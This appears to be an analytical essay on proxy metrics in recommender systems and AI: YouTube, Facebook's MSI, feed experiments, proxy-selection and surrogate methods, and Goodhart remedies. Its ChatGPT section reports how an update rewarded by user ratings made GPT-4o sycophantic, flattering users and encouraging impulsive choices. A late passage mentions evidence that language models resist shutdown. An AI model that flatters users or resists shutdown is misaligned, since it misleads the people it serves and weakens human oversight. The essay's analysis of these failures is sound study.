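YouTube once tuned its search results and suggestions to get more views. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, because a click counted even if the viewer left within seconds. In 2012 YouTube said it now favoured videos that increased total viewing time, and explained, "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier." The company also wanted to compete with television and bring in more revenue for video creators.

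Views immediately fell by 20%, and watch time rose. YouTube took the rise as a sign of better recommendations, but the system was now optimized to raise watch time, so the increase showed only that the optimization worked. The announcement included no separate evidence that viewers were happier.

YouTube later conceded in a post that not all watch time is equal. A spokeswoman said the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes (Bergen and Shaw, 2019, *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*). The surveys ask people to rate a video they watched from one to five stars, and YouTube counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five.

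Suppose people watch a gossip video for 10 minutes on average, and 40% of them would rate it highly. They watch a cooking lesson for 6 minutes on average, and 80% would rate it highly. The gossip video has more watch time. But if satisfied and dissatisfied viewers watch for equally long, the lesson has more valued watch time, with 4.8 minutes per viewer compared to 4.

Few people fill in surveys, so YouTube trains a model to predict everyone's ratings and holds back some real answers to check the predictions. The ranking then uses the predicted ratings along with clicks, watch time and other signals. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) reports that the objectives in such a system compete with one another and that the system's selection of videos biases the feedback.

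Ratings from people who chose to watch a video also can't show how it affects anyone else. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw that a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its five latest videos. YouTube accepts the general point, citing viewers who are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. It therefore has human evaluators judge videos for accuracy and potential harm, trains models on their judgements, and demotes videos classified as "borderline", however much viewers like them.

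YouTube reports that this demotion, which began in 2019, led to a 70% drop in US watch time of borderline videos recommended from channels people didn't subscribe to. That is good evidence that the demotion reduced viewing, but it doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs changed. YouTube now lists "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of its algorithm's two goals. Satisfaction is probably closer to well-being than clicks were, but none of these company accounts includes a measure of viewers' health, knowledge or well-being.

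### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook was also using surveys years before it changed its main metric. *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (Zhang and Chen, 2016) described a panel of over a thousand people who rated their feeds every day. A much larger change came in 2018, when chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over professionally made content, especially video. He said research had found that passive viewing was worse for well-being, and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) described the aim as making the feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation".

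In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to show that the company also had a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

The new metric, known inside the company as MSI, gave points for each interaction. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports these values from an internal note:

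| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment needed about five words to count as significant. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

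Engineers had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some people's posts extra likes or comments to predict how much more those people would post. The weights therefore reflected what encouraged people to post as well as what they found meaningful. Many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet even a reshare with no added text counted five times as much as a like.

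A comment earned the same points whether it was friendly or furious. Suppose a holiday photo gets 60 likes and 3 significant comments from close friends, which makes 150 points. A political post gets 10 likes, 30 angry emojis and 20 significant comments from people insulting one another, which makes 760. Even if everyone involved is a stranger, the political post gets 228.

By the company's measures, the change mostly worked. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a later internal note that time looking at the News Feed rose. In India, however, the change reduced the number of daily users with Android phones, and by September 2018 Facebook was mixing more video back into the feed in 11 countries.

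Facebook also tested whether its recent ranking changes had achieved their announced aim. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and compared those who had the changes with a holdout group that had gone without them for six months. General well-being did not differ between the groups, but the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher with the new ranking.

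The survey was big enough that its null result means any average benefit to the users who got the new ranking was probably very small. If half the respondents were in each group, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.018 standard deviations, or 0.035 points on a typical ten-point life-satisfaction scale. With only 10,000 people in the holdout group, it would have had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations.

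But the survey couldn't detect harm that reached both groups. Publishers and political parties had changed what they posted, and people in the holdout group could see those posts too. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". If nastier posts made everyone slightly more miserable, the difference between the groups would have stayed at zero. The French study of job placement avoided a similar problem by comparing whole labour markets.

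Nobody has measured how large this wider effect was. Parties and publishers had an interest in blaming the algorithm for their own conduct, and BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on public pages about politics and society in Spain, but the rise came in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence, which could easily explain much of it. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

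Facebook's own analyses are harder to dismiss. In November 2018, a company researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and then found the same pattern well beyond BuzzFeed. Data scientists traced much of the problem to a part of the ranking formula that favoured posts likely to attract comments and shares as people passed them along in long chains. In early tests, reducing the influence of that part on civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020.

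Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it to everything. According to an internal memo, he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI to improve well-being, but now other improvements could launch only if they didn't materially reduce it.

Some improvements did not reduce user activity. Facebook at first gave the angry emoji five points, like the other reactions, although posts that attracted it were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. It cut the value to 1.5 points and then, around October 2020, to zero. Staff had considered half a point, and asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before.

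Penalties for individual posts were less reliable. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software classified as bad, which was enough to push most of them far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top even after their scores were halved.

Facebook has since made more use of surveys in its ranking. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system for short videos that asks randomly chosen users how well a video matches their interests, trains a model to predict the answers, and adds the predictions to the ranking formula. When the new model predicted that a video would match someone's interests, it was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the company's old rules of thumb. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and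 total engagement rose by 5.2%.

The better ratings are weak evidence on their own, because Meta trained the model on answers to that same question. The rise in engagement is a more independent sign that people liked the change. Neither measures well-being, though, and matching someone's interests can harm it. For example, a stream of diet videos may closely match the interests of a person with an eating disorder and make the disorder worse.

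### Experiments that measured more than engagement

Outside researchers have started to measure some of what the companies leave out. Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in 2022 by showing people tweets from their personalised timelines and asking whether they wanted to see such tweets. Cunningham and colleagues report that the answers were 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets. Users also said that political tweets the algorithm recommended left them angry or sad, but an engagement metric would have counted an angry reply to one of those tweets as a success.

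The audit measured what people wanted and felt, but didn't change their feeds. Researchers can now change feeds without a platform's help by writing a browser extension that reorders posts before they reach the screen. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment that did this with 1,256 people on X (formerly Twitter). A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers showed some people more of these posts and others fewer. People who saw fewer felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. The usual engagement metrics did not change significantly.

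*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment on such changes so far, randomly assigned 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer to the normal feed or one of five alternatives. Two reordered posts and comments to favour compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of those also pushed down insults and outrage. Two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties and the other with posts likely to interest both sides. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election.

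| Outcome | Average effect of the five alternatives |
|---|---|
| Index of hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap between feelings for own party and the other | −1.5 points out of 100 |
| General trust in other people | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Quality of experience on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.2 minutes a day |
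| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence | No significant effect |

Stray and colleagues point out that the gap in feelings between the parties has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so a fall of 1.5 points undoes about two and a half years of growth. But part of the fall came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which isn't obviously progress.

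The result could also be luck. With ten main outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive was about 40% if the tests were independent. But all five alternatives moved hostility in the same direction, and the ten-day experiment on X found a similar effect, of 2.1 points, so a small real effect seems likely.

The best alternative would depend on which outcome mattered most. Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations, but it worsened people's experience by 0.068 and didn't improve their knowledge of the news, which was its purpose. Favouring constructive posts while pushing down outrage reduced hostility by nearly as much, 0.042, without significantly worsening people's experience.

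The null result on well-being doesn't rule out a small effect. If the well-being measure was about as precise as the hostility index, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations or more. Cunningham and colleagues found that even big ranking changes typically move such broad outcomes by less than 0.05. In 2020, researchers working with Meta tested removing reshares, reducing posts from like-minded sources and restoring chronological feeds. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

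All these experiments changed what participants saw while everyone else went on posting as before. Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform made the change for all its users, because creators would then have a reason to write more constructive posts. Facebook's experience suggests that creators would respond, though perhaps by imitating whatever the classifier scores highly. There may soon be evidence on this because, according to *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, members of the team are building open-source ranking tools for users of the social network Bluesky to try.

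Ranking changes can also have effects nobody intended. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports on a campaign that altered at most one in 400 of the videos a platform recommended. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2% and use at night by nearly 15%. A company that tracked only total use would have seen a modest success and missed the larger rise at night, which may have meant that users lost sleep.

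Meta has worked with university researchers on an experiment that changes volunteers' Facebook feeds in response to their direct feedback over several months. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* announced the experiment and described its aim but gave no results.

### Why engagement might still be a fair measure

Engagement is better evidence of what people value than its reputation suggests. Using an app is voluntary, and years of repeated use are harder to fake than a survey answer. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, the time those users spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. Twitter users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

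The chronological feeds raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, so removing the algorithm can make a feed worse. This doesn't show that engagement favours trustworthy posts, because the normal feeds also used separate quality scores.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, largely agreed that a change which helps in the short run rarely hurts in the long run. Their view contradicts the common objection that engagement rewards whatever grabs people today and drives them away later. At Netflix, a decision based on two weeks of data would have matched one based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

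The exceptions often involve quality. Facebook removed several quality terms, including ones against clickbait, from some users' ranking. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos and lost 0.5% of watch time in the first three weeks, but more than recovered it within three months. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's results worse for some people, they put more effort into rephrasing their searches at first, then gradually came back less often.

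These exceptions are evidence against measuring success by clicks and minutes over a week or two, but they support using long-term retention. People eventually got tired of clickbait and bad search results, and retention reflected that.

Surveys, the obvious alternative, also have problems. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that small changes in wording could alter the results. A company can also try different questions until one justifies a change it already wants to make. Former Facebook employees have said the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

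Long-term retention is probably a reasonable guide to whether people enjoy a service, and for music or comedy that may be most of what matters. It is a much weaker guide to harms that users don't notice or can't easily avoid, such as lost sleep. It also leaves out effects on people who don't use the service, such as voters who never open Facebook but are affected by politicians who learned to campaign there.

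### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Chatbot developers can collect approval even more directly than social platforms, because users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that had learned partly from these ratings. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

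OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

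Suppose, as an example of how this could happen, that a user describes a bad business plan. In this invented case, the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, but users rate the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 | Frank |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 | Flattering |

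Two changes that each shifted 20% of the weight towards pleasing users would look harmless in separate tests, but together they would reverse the result.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the model's sycophancy before launch. The model generally did well on standard tests of its abilities and behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. A small trial with real users also went well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test and trial results, and launched the model because the trial users seemed to like it.

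The trial was a poor check because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, although nobody could quantify it.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on a Friday, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

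OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, let some volunteers try new models early, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. These changes should make another flattering model easier to catch. But OpenAI would still be judging the model by its answers, and someone can get honest answers from a chatbot all day when they would be better off calling a friend. In its account, OpenAI doesn't report how many people acted on bad advice that weekend or whether anyone's well-being changed.

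Some research has studied chatbots' effects on users as well as their answers. The forum post links to a randomised trial of chatbots' psychosocial effects and to work by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab on emotional well-being among ChatGPT users. But measuring well-being in a study is different from using it to decide whether to approve an update.

ChatGPT has enough users for a much more ambitious test, one that could detect a change of 0.01 points in life satisfaction. By the earlier calculation, this would take about 1.25 million people, or 0.25% of the number who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. The pace of updates is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it might replace an update before a trial of it finished. Keeping a holdout group like Facebook's on an older version for six months would instead measure the combined effect of the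 updates everyone else received.

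## How to choose a proxy and limit what is done with it

A company that keeps a holdout group for six months still has to decide this week whether to launch its next update, so it needs a proxy. Large technology companies can choose one by checking which quick measurements in their past experiments later agreed with the slow ones. But a system that searches hard enough can find the weak points of even a good proxy, so researchers have also studied how to limit that search and when to change the metric.

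### Detectability against agreement

A company's north star metric, the measure it most wants to raise, might be the number of people who use its service each day. In a typical experiment, the company gives a new feature to a small share of users for a week or two. Most features change the north star too little to detect in that time, and the effect may grow or fade later.

A good proxy needs detectability and agreement. Detectability, which papers call sensitivity, is how often the metric shows a statistically clear effect. Agreement is how closely its short-term effects follow the long-term effects on the north star. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, with daily active users as the north star. More detectable metrics tended to agree less with the long-term north star.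 The short-term value of the north star itself agreed best but was the least detectable.

Zito and colleagues then combined metrics into weighted averages and looked for weights where any change that improved one property would worsen the other. These weights form a Pareto front, and a team still has to choose among them. Weights that do best on 300 old experiments do so partly by luck, so the researchers tested their choice on more than 500 experiments from the following six months.

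The proxy showed a clear effect 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star clearly moved, the proxy had detected it 72% of the time, against about 40% for the short-term north star. The two never clearly moved in opposite directions in these experiments, and did so less than 1% of the time in other analyses.

*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023), a second paper from the same line of work, uses a table of 554 tests to illustrate how to score a proxy. The table is synthetic, according to its caption, so the numbers are an example rather than a finding.

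| Proxy in the short term | North star fell | North star showed no clear change | North star rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | 20 | 90 | 5 |
| No clear change | 10 | 300 | 8 |
| Rose | 2 | 85 | 34 |

The proxy moved clearly in 236 tests and the north star in only 79. In those 79, the proxy agreed 54 times, pointed the wrong way 7 times and missed the effect 18 times. The proxy score is agreements minus mistakes, divided by the number of tests in which the north star moved:

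(54 − 7) / 79 = 0.59.

The score doesn't count the middle column, which holds most of the launches. A company that launched every change with a clear rise in the proxy would launch 121 changes. Of these, 34 clearly helped the north star, 2 clearly hurt it, and 85 had no clear effect. Some of the 85 probably helped a little. In the real experiments that Zito and colleagues studied, changes like these helped the north star on average, but nobody could tell which individual changes helped.

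The best proxy also depends on the size of the experiment. Tripuraneni and colleagues define a proxy's quality as

r / √(1 + N/T),

where r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the north star, N is the variance of the chance error in the proxy's measured effect, and T is the variance of its true effects across experiments. N shrinks as the number of users grows, but r stays the same. Take two invented metrics.

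| Metric | r | N/T with 1 million users | Quality with 1 million users | Quality with 16 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Return visits | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Clicks are a better guide than return visits in the small experiment, but return visits are better in the large one. In 307 real tests, a combined proxy with weights adjusted to each test's size had a proxy score of 0.67. The most detectable single metric showed clear effects twice as often as the combined proxy but had a proxy score of 0.22.

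Chance can make a proxy look better than it is. Suppose the group that gets a new feature happens to contain a few more keen users. These users click more and come back more, so the proxy and the north star both rise even if the feature did nothing. In a simulated example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, while the errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The measured effects then have a correlation of 0.53. Many of the real metrics they studied had error correlations of about 0.6, so they fit a statistical model to separate true effects from error before choosing weights.

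Comparing effects across randomised experiments protects against noise and against correlations that aren't causal, as long as past experiments included the kind of action that breaks those correlations. For example, extra heartbeats predicted death among patients, but if researchers had compared each drug's effect on extra heartbeats with its effect on deaths across many trials, the link might have looked much weaker.

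### Predicting the outcome with a surrogate index

A company may have few long experiments but years of records on ordinary users. In 2019 the economist Susan Athey and three colleagues proposed using such records to build a surrogate index. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the index as combining many short-term measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome. An analyst fits a model to the historical data, uses it to predict the outcome for everyone in a new experiment, and compares the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

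Suppose 70% of people who use an app often in their first two weeks are still using it a year later, compared with 40% of the rest. A new alert system raises the share of frequent users from 50% to 60%. Predicted one-year retention rises from 55% to 58%, and the company has this prediction within two weeks.

The key assumption is surrogacy. Once the short-term measurements are known, learning whether someone got the new feature must add nothing to the prediction:

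E[Y | S, X, A] = E[Y | S, X],

where Y is the long-term outcome, S the short-term measurements, X the user's earlier characteristics and A whether the user got the feature. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two more assumptions: the experiment assigned people at random, given X, and the link from S and X to Y is the same in the historical data as in the experiment.

Surrogacy fails if the alerts also affect retention in a way the index doesn't capture. If they annoy people enough to lower retention by 5 points at every level of use, true retention falls from 55% to 53% while the index predicts a rise to 58%. Facebook saw the reverse when it limited notifications to relevant ones. Sigerson and colleagues report that time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.

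Including more short-term measurements can capture more of these routes, but it doesn't separate the effect of frequent use from the effect of free time. People with a lot of free time use an app more and also keep it longer. If the index treats that whole association as an effect of frequent use, it overestimates what the alerts will achieve, even if they annoy nobody.

A company can test surrogacy by running a few experiments until the final outcome is known. Among people with the same index, those who got the new feature should do as well on that outcome as those who didn't. This is the equal-score audit with the new feature as the left-out variable.

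Results from such tests are mixed. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that estimates from the index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A targeting rule that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice. By contrast, Sigerson and colleagues report that methods using only records of ordinary behaviour were often biased when compared with a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

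A biased index may be good enough for a company that cares mainly about launch decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, Netflix gains more by running more, shorter experiments than it would by waiting for more reliable results.

The platform experts whom Sigerson and colleagues brought together mostly preferred a simpler proxy, the short-term value of the north star metric itself. They found it hard to beat, and managers stop trusting an index when nobody can explain why it moved. It works less well for rare events, such as travel bookings, and for completely new products. It can also show the direction of a long-term effect correctly but not its size. A notification badge at Pinterest first raised daily users by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. The experts concluded that there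 is no substitute for a well-run long experiment, and few platforms have run enough of them to identify good proxies.

### Blending the proxy with the north star

Often a company can see the north star at the end of an experiment, but the reading is too noisy to settle anything. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, asks what to do when this reading and the proxy disagree. The proposed answer is to judge the experiment by

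Z = aP + (1 − a)Y,

where P is the measured effect on the proxy, Y is now the measured effect on the north star, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The company launches the change if Z is clearly above zero.

Y contains only chance error, which shrinks as the experiment grows. P usually has less chance error relative to its size, but it also differs from the north star in what it measures, and adding users doesn't remove that difference. A small experiment should therefore rely mostly on P, and a huge one almost entirely on Y.

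Chou derives an approximate formula for the best weights in reasonably large experiments. With the settings from Chou's main simulation, where true effects on the two metrics have a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives these results.

| Users in each group | Weight on proxy | Weight on north star |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 5,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 20,000 | 11% | 89% |

In this simulation, true effects on the proxy are typically ten times as large as those on the north star, so the proxy still has a lot of influence even at a weight of 11%.

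In the simulation, a company that looks only at the proxy launches a larger share of the changes that do nothing for the north star as its experiments get bigger. With the same settings, it would launch about 28% of these changes with 1,000 users per group and about 45% with 20,000. This is because about half of them raise the proxy, and a larger experiment is better at detecting the rise. A company using the blend would also launch about 28% with 1,000 users per group, but only about 21% with 20,000.

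That is still four times the 5% rate from judging by the north star alone. The blend accepts these launches because Chou chose the weights to maximise total gains in the north star, and a launch with no effect on it does not reduce that total. A company that has to maintain every feature it launches, or whose useless features might harm something the north star does not measure, has reason to use a stricter rule.

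Chou also applied the method to 15 Netflix tests with 50 variants, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star. About 60% of the variants had a clear effect on clicks and about 25% on plays. With fewer than about 2 million users per group, the formula puts all the weight on clicks. The weight on clicks falls to 52% at 5 million users, the median size, and to about 10% at 25 million. By Chou's estimates, the blend does better than either metric alone across the range of sizes in the data. The analysis implies that a company with an excellent proxy should run more and smaller experiments, while one with a poor proxy should run fewer and larger ones.

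### What these methods take for granted

All of these methods rely on the north star being correct. In the studies above, it was daily active users, revenue or plays, none of which measures health or well-being. A hospital system that used medical spending as its north star could follow every step perfectly and end up with a proxy that responds faster and more detectably but still underestimates the needs of Black patients.

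Even as a business measure, the north star can be hard to measure reliably. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) compared 69 candidate proxies with a north star defined as profit during each experiment and the four weeks after it, and found that the north star was the least reliably measured of all 70 metrics. When a proxy disagrees with such a north star, the proxy may sometimes be more accurate.

The methods also assume that future experiments will resemble past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues treat each experiment's true effects as independent draws from one fixed distribution, and accept that this assumption is too strong for some applications. It is plausible for small adjustments to a recommendation system, but much less so for a learned system that finds behaviour nobody has tried. For example, a record of ordinary road experiments would have contained nothing like the simulated traffic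 controller that stopped cars on a ramp.

A better proxy can fail sooner because platforms optimise it harder. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. When effects on a metric are easier to detect, platforms can declare more winners, which increases the optimisation pressure. At the company that Zito and colleagues studied, engineers also added some of the metrics that correlated with the north star directly to their machine-learning systems. This led to several launches that improved long-term use, but it also means that old experiments no longer reliably show how those metrics behave.

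To slow this down, Zito and colleagues sensibly advise teams to first try larger or longer experiments, or to count only the users whom a change affects, because these improve the measurement of the north star itself. Teams that do adopt a proxy should refit its weights regularly, as Zito's company does every five or six months. They should also keep a group of users who get none of the changes launched because of that proxy. Such groups revealed slightly harmful launches that the individual experiments had missed.

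### Holding features fixed or switching the proxy

Neither a perfect record of experiments nor a perfect blend helps with features left out of the north star. For those features, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose limiting the optimisation itself. In their online recommender, the proxy counted only revenue and quality, and full optimisation drove diversity and community well-being to zero.

One remedy is to forbid the system from changing the features that the proxy omits. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in the true value, provided the proxy correctly measures the value of the features it includes. If the recommender starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with a true value of 18, and must keep diversity and well-being at 6, it ends at about (3.7, 3.7, 6, 6). The true value rises to 19.5, whereas without the rule it falls to 14.1.

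The rule stops the system from taking resources from whatever the proxy omits, but it also blocks good trades. A recommender that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) has no unused resources, so it can't improve, even though its state is worth 16 and the best state is worth 20. The rule also requires the system to leave alone a large set of features that its designers may be unable to list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain hard.

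Their other remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that it always contains the features with the highest marginal value, which in this example is 1/(2s) for a feature at level s. Suppose the recommender has reached level 6 on revenue and quality and 3.7 on diversity and well-being. The marginal value is 1/12, or about 0.08, for revenue and quality and about 0.14 for diversity and well-being, so the designers should switch the proxy to diversity and well-being.

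The true value then rises from 19.5 to 20 as the system moves back towards (5, 5, 5, 5). But if the designers leave the new proxy in place, the system will do the same damage in reverse and finish at (0, 0, 7.1, 7.1). The guarantee holds only near the state where they chose the proxy, so they have to act before the system moves far.

It also requires the system to be efficient, meaning that whenever it gives up some of an omitted feature, it uses everything this frees to raise the proxy. Without that condition, a system could destroy most of the diversity on the service for a tiny rise in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the only completely safe choice in that case is to switch the system off at once.

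Combining the two remedies works best in theory. At each step, the proxy contains only the features with the highest and lowest marginal values, and the system must hold the others fixed. From (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7), the system could first trade revenue against diversity until both reach 5, then trade quality against well-being until both reach 5. Under some further conditions, such as steadily diminishing returns, this process always approaches the best possible state.

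Neth objects that the remedy assumes away the original problem. The designers left out community well-being because they couldn't measure it. To switch proxies, they would have to measure every feature and how much each one adds to the true value in every state. To combine the remedies, they would have to hold constant features they can't observe.

The objection is right about features that nobody can measure, but weaker for features that are only slow or expensive to measure. Although training might require measuring well-being millions of times, choosing the next proxy requires only a rough ranking of the features, which a company might get from a survey every few months. The system must then change the service slowly enough for these surveys to keep up.

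### Stopping when things get worse

Neth offers a less demanding rule, called "chill optimization". People choose the best proxy they can, start optimising it, and stop if the true value begins to fall. Then they try to build a better proxy and start again. They only need to know whether things are getting better or worse, so they don't have to measure each feature or know how good things are.

The rule works against any cause of divergence that shows up in the true value, including causes nobody thought of. It does not guarantee reaching the best state, or even improving on the starting point, since the true value may fall from the first step. It also depends on how quickly a fall in the true value is detected. Suppose the recommender starts at (3, 3, 6, 6) and the company checks the true value each time the proxy rises by another 2 points.

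| Proxy | True value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20 |
| 12 | 19.5 |
| 14 | 16 |

If the company sees the drop from 20 to 19.5 immediately, it stops with almost all of the gain. But a drop that small is easy to mistake for noise. If the company waits for one more reading, the service is worse than when it started, at 18.

Outcomes can also fall for reasons unrelated to the system, such as a bad winter, so the company needs a comparison group to avoid wrongly blaming the proxy. Someone must also be able to stop the system. Neth notes some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

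*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) found that when an imperfect proxy was optimised, the true reward often rose and then fell, across a wide range of environments and rewards. It derives an early stopping method that provably avoids the fall, so nobody has to notice it first, and limits how far the result can be from the best achievable. The proof applies to a formal model of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't cover cases such as a police chief changing how officers record crime.

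### Several proxies and minimum levels

A system that has to do well on several proxies at once can't as easily exploit an error in one of them. When the health ministry chose among 10,000 programmes, huge errors in 1% of the scores made its ten winners no better than a random choice. Suppose the ministry instead runs two independent pilots of each programme and ranks programmes by the lower of their two scores. On average, only one programme will have a huge error in both, so about nine of the ten winners will be excellent.

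This works because the errors are independent. If the same clerk enters both scores in the wrong units, the second pilot adds nothing. Manheim makes the same point about schools, where testing more subjects won't help if pupils cheat on all the tests. Neth points out that a set of proxies can still miss whatever none of them measures. For designers who are unsure what the true reward is, Karwowski offers a related method that trains the system to do as well as possible in the worst case.

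Adding a measure of something a metric omits can help even if the measure is poor. Manheim observes that judging a school half on reading and half on arithmetic gives science, art and physical education a weight of zero. The number of hours spent on art is a poor measure of what pupils learn, but counting those hours makes cancelling the classes less attractive.

Keeping the measures separate also matters. A school district that teaches more pupils from groups that score poorly everywhere can have a lower average score than its neighbour while doing better for every group, so comparing averages would penalise the better district.

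A separate measure can also be used to set a floor, a level below which the system must not let the omitted feature fall. The system gets no credit for raising the feature. Suppose the recommender starts at (3, 3, 6, 6) and has the same floor for diversity and well-being. Fully optimising revenue and quality then gives these results.

| Floor for diversity and well-being | Revenue and quality at the end | True value at the end |
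|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 19.5 |

Any floor from 3 to 6 improves on the starting value of 18, and a floor of 4 achieves nearly all the possible gain, so the designers don't need to find the ideal one. They need much less information to set a useful floor than to choose the right weight for community well-being.

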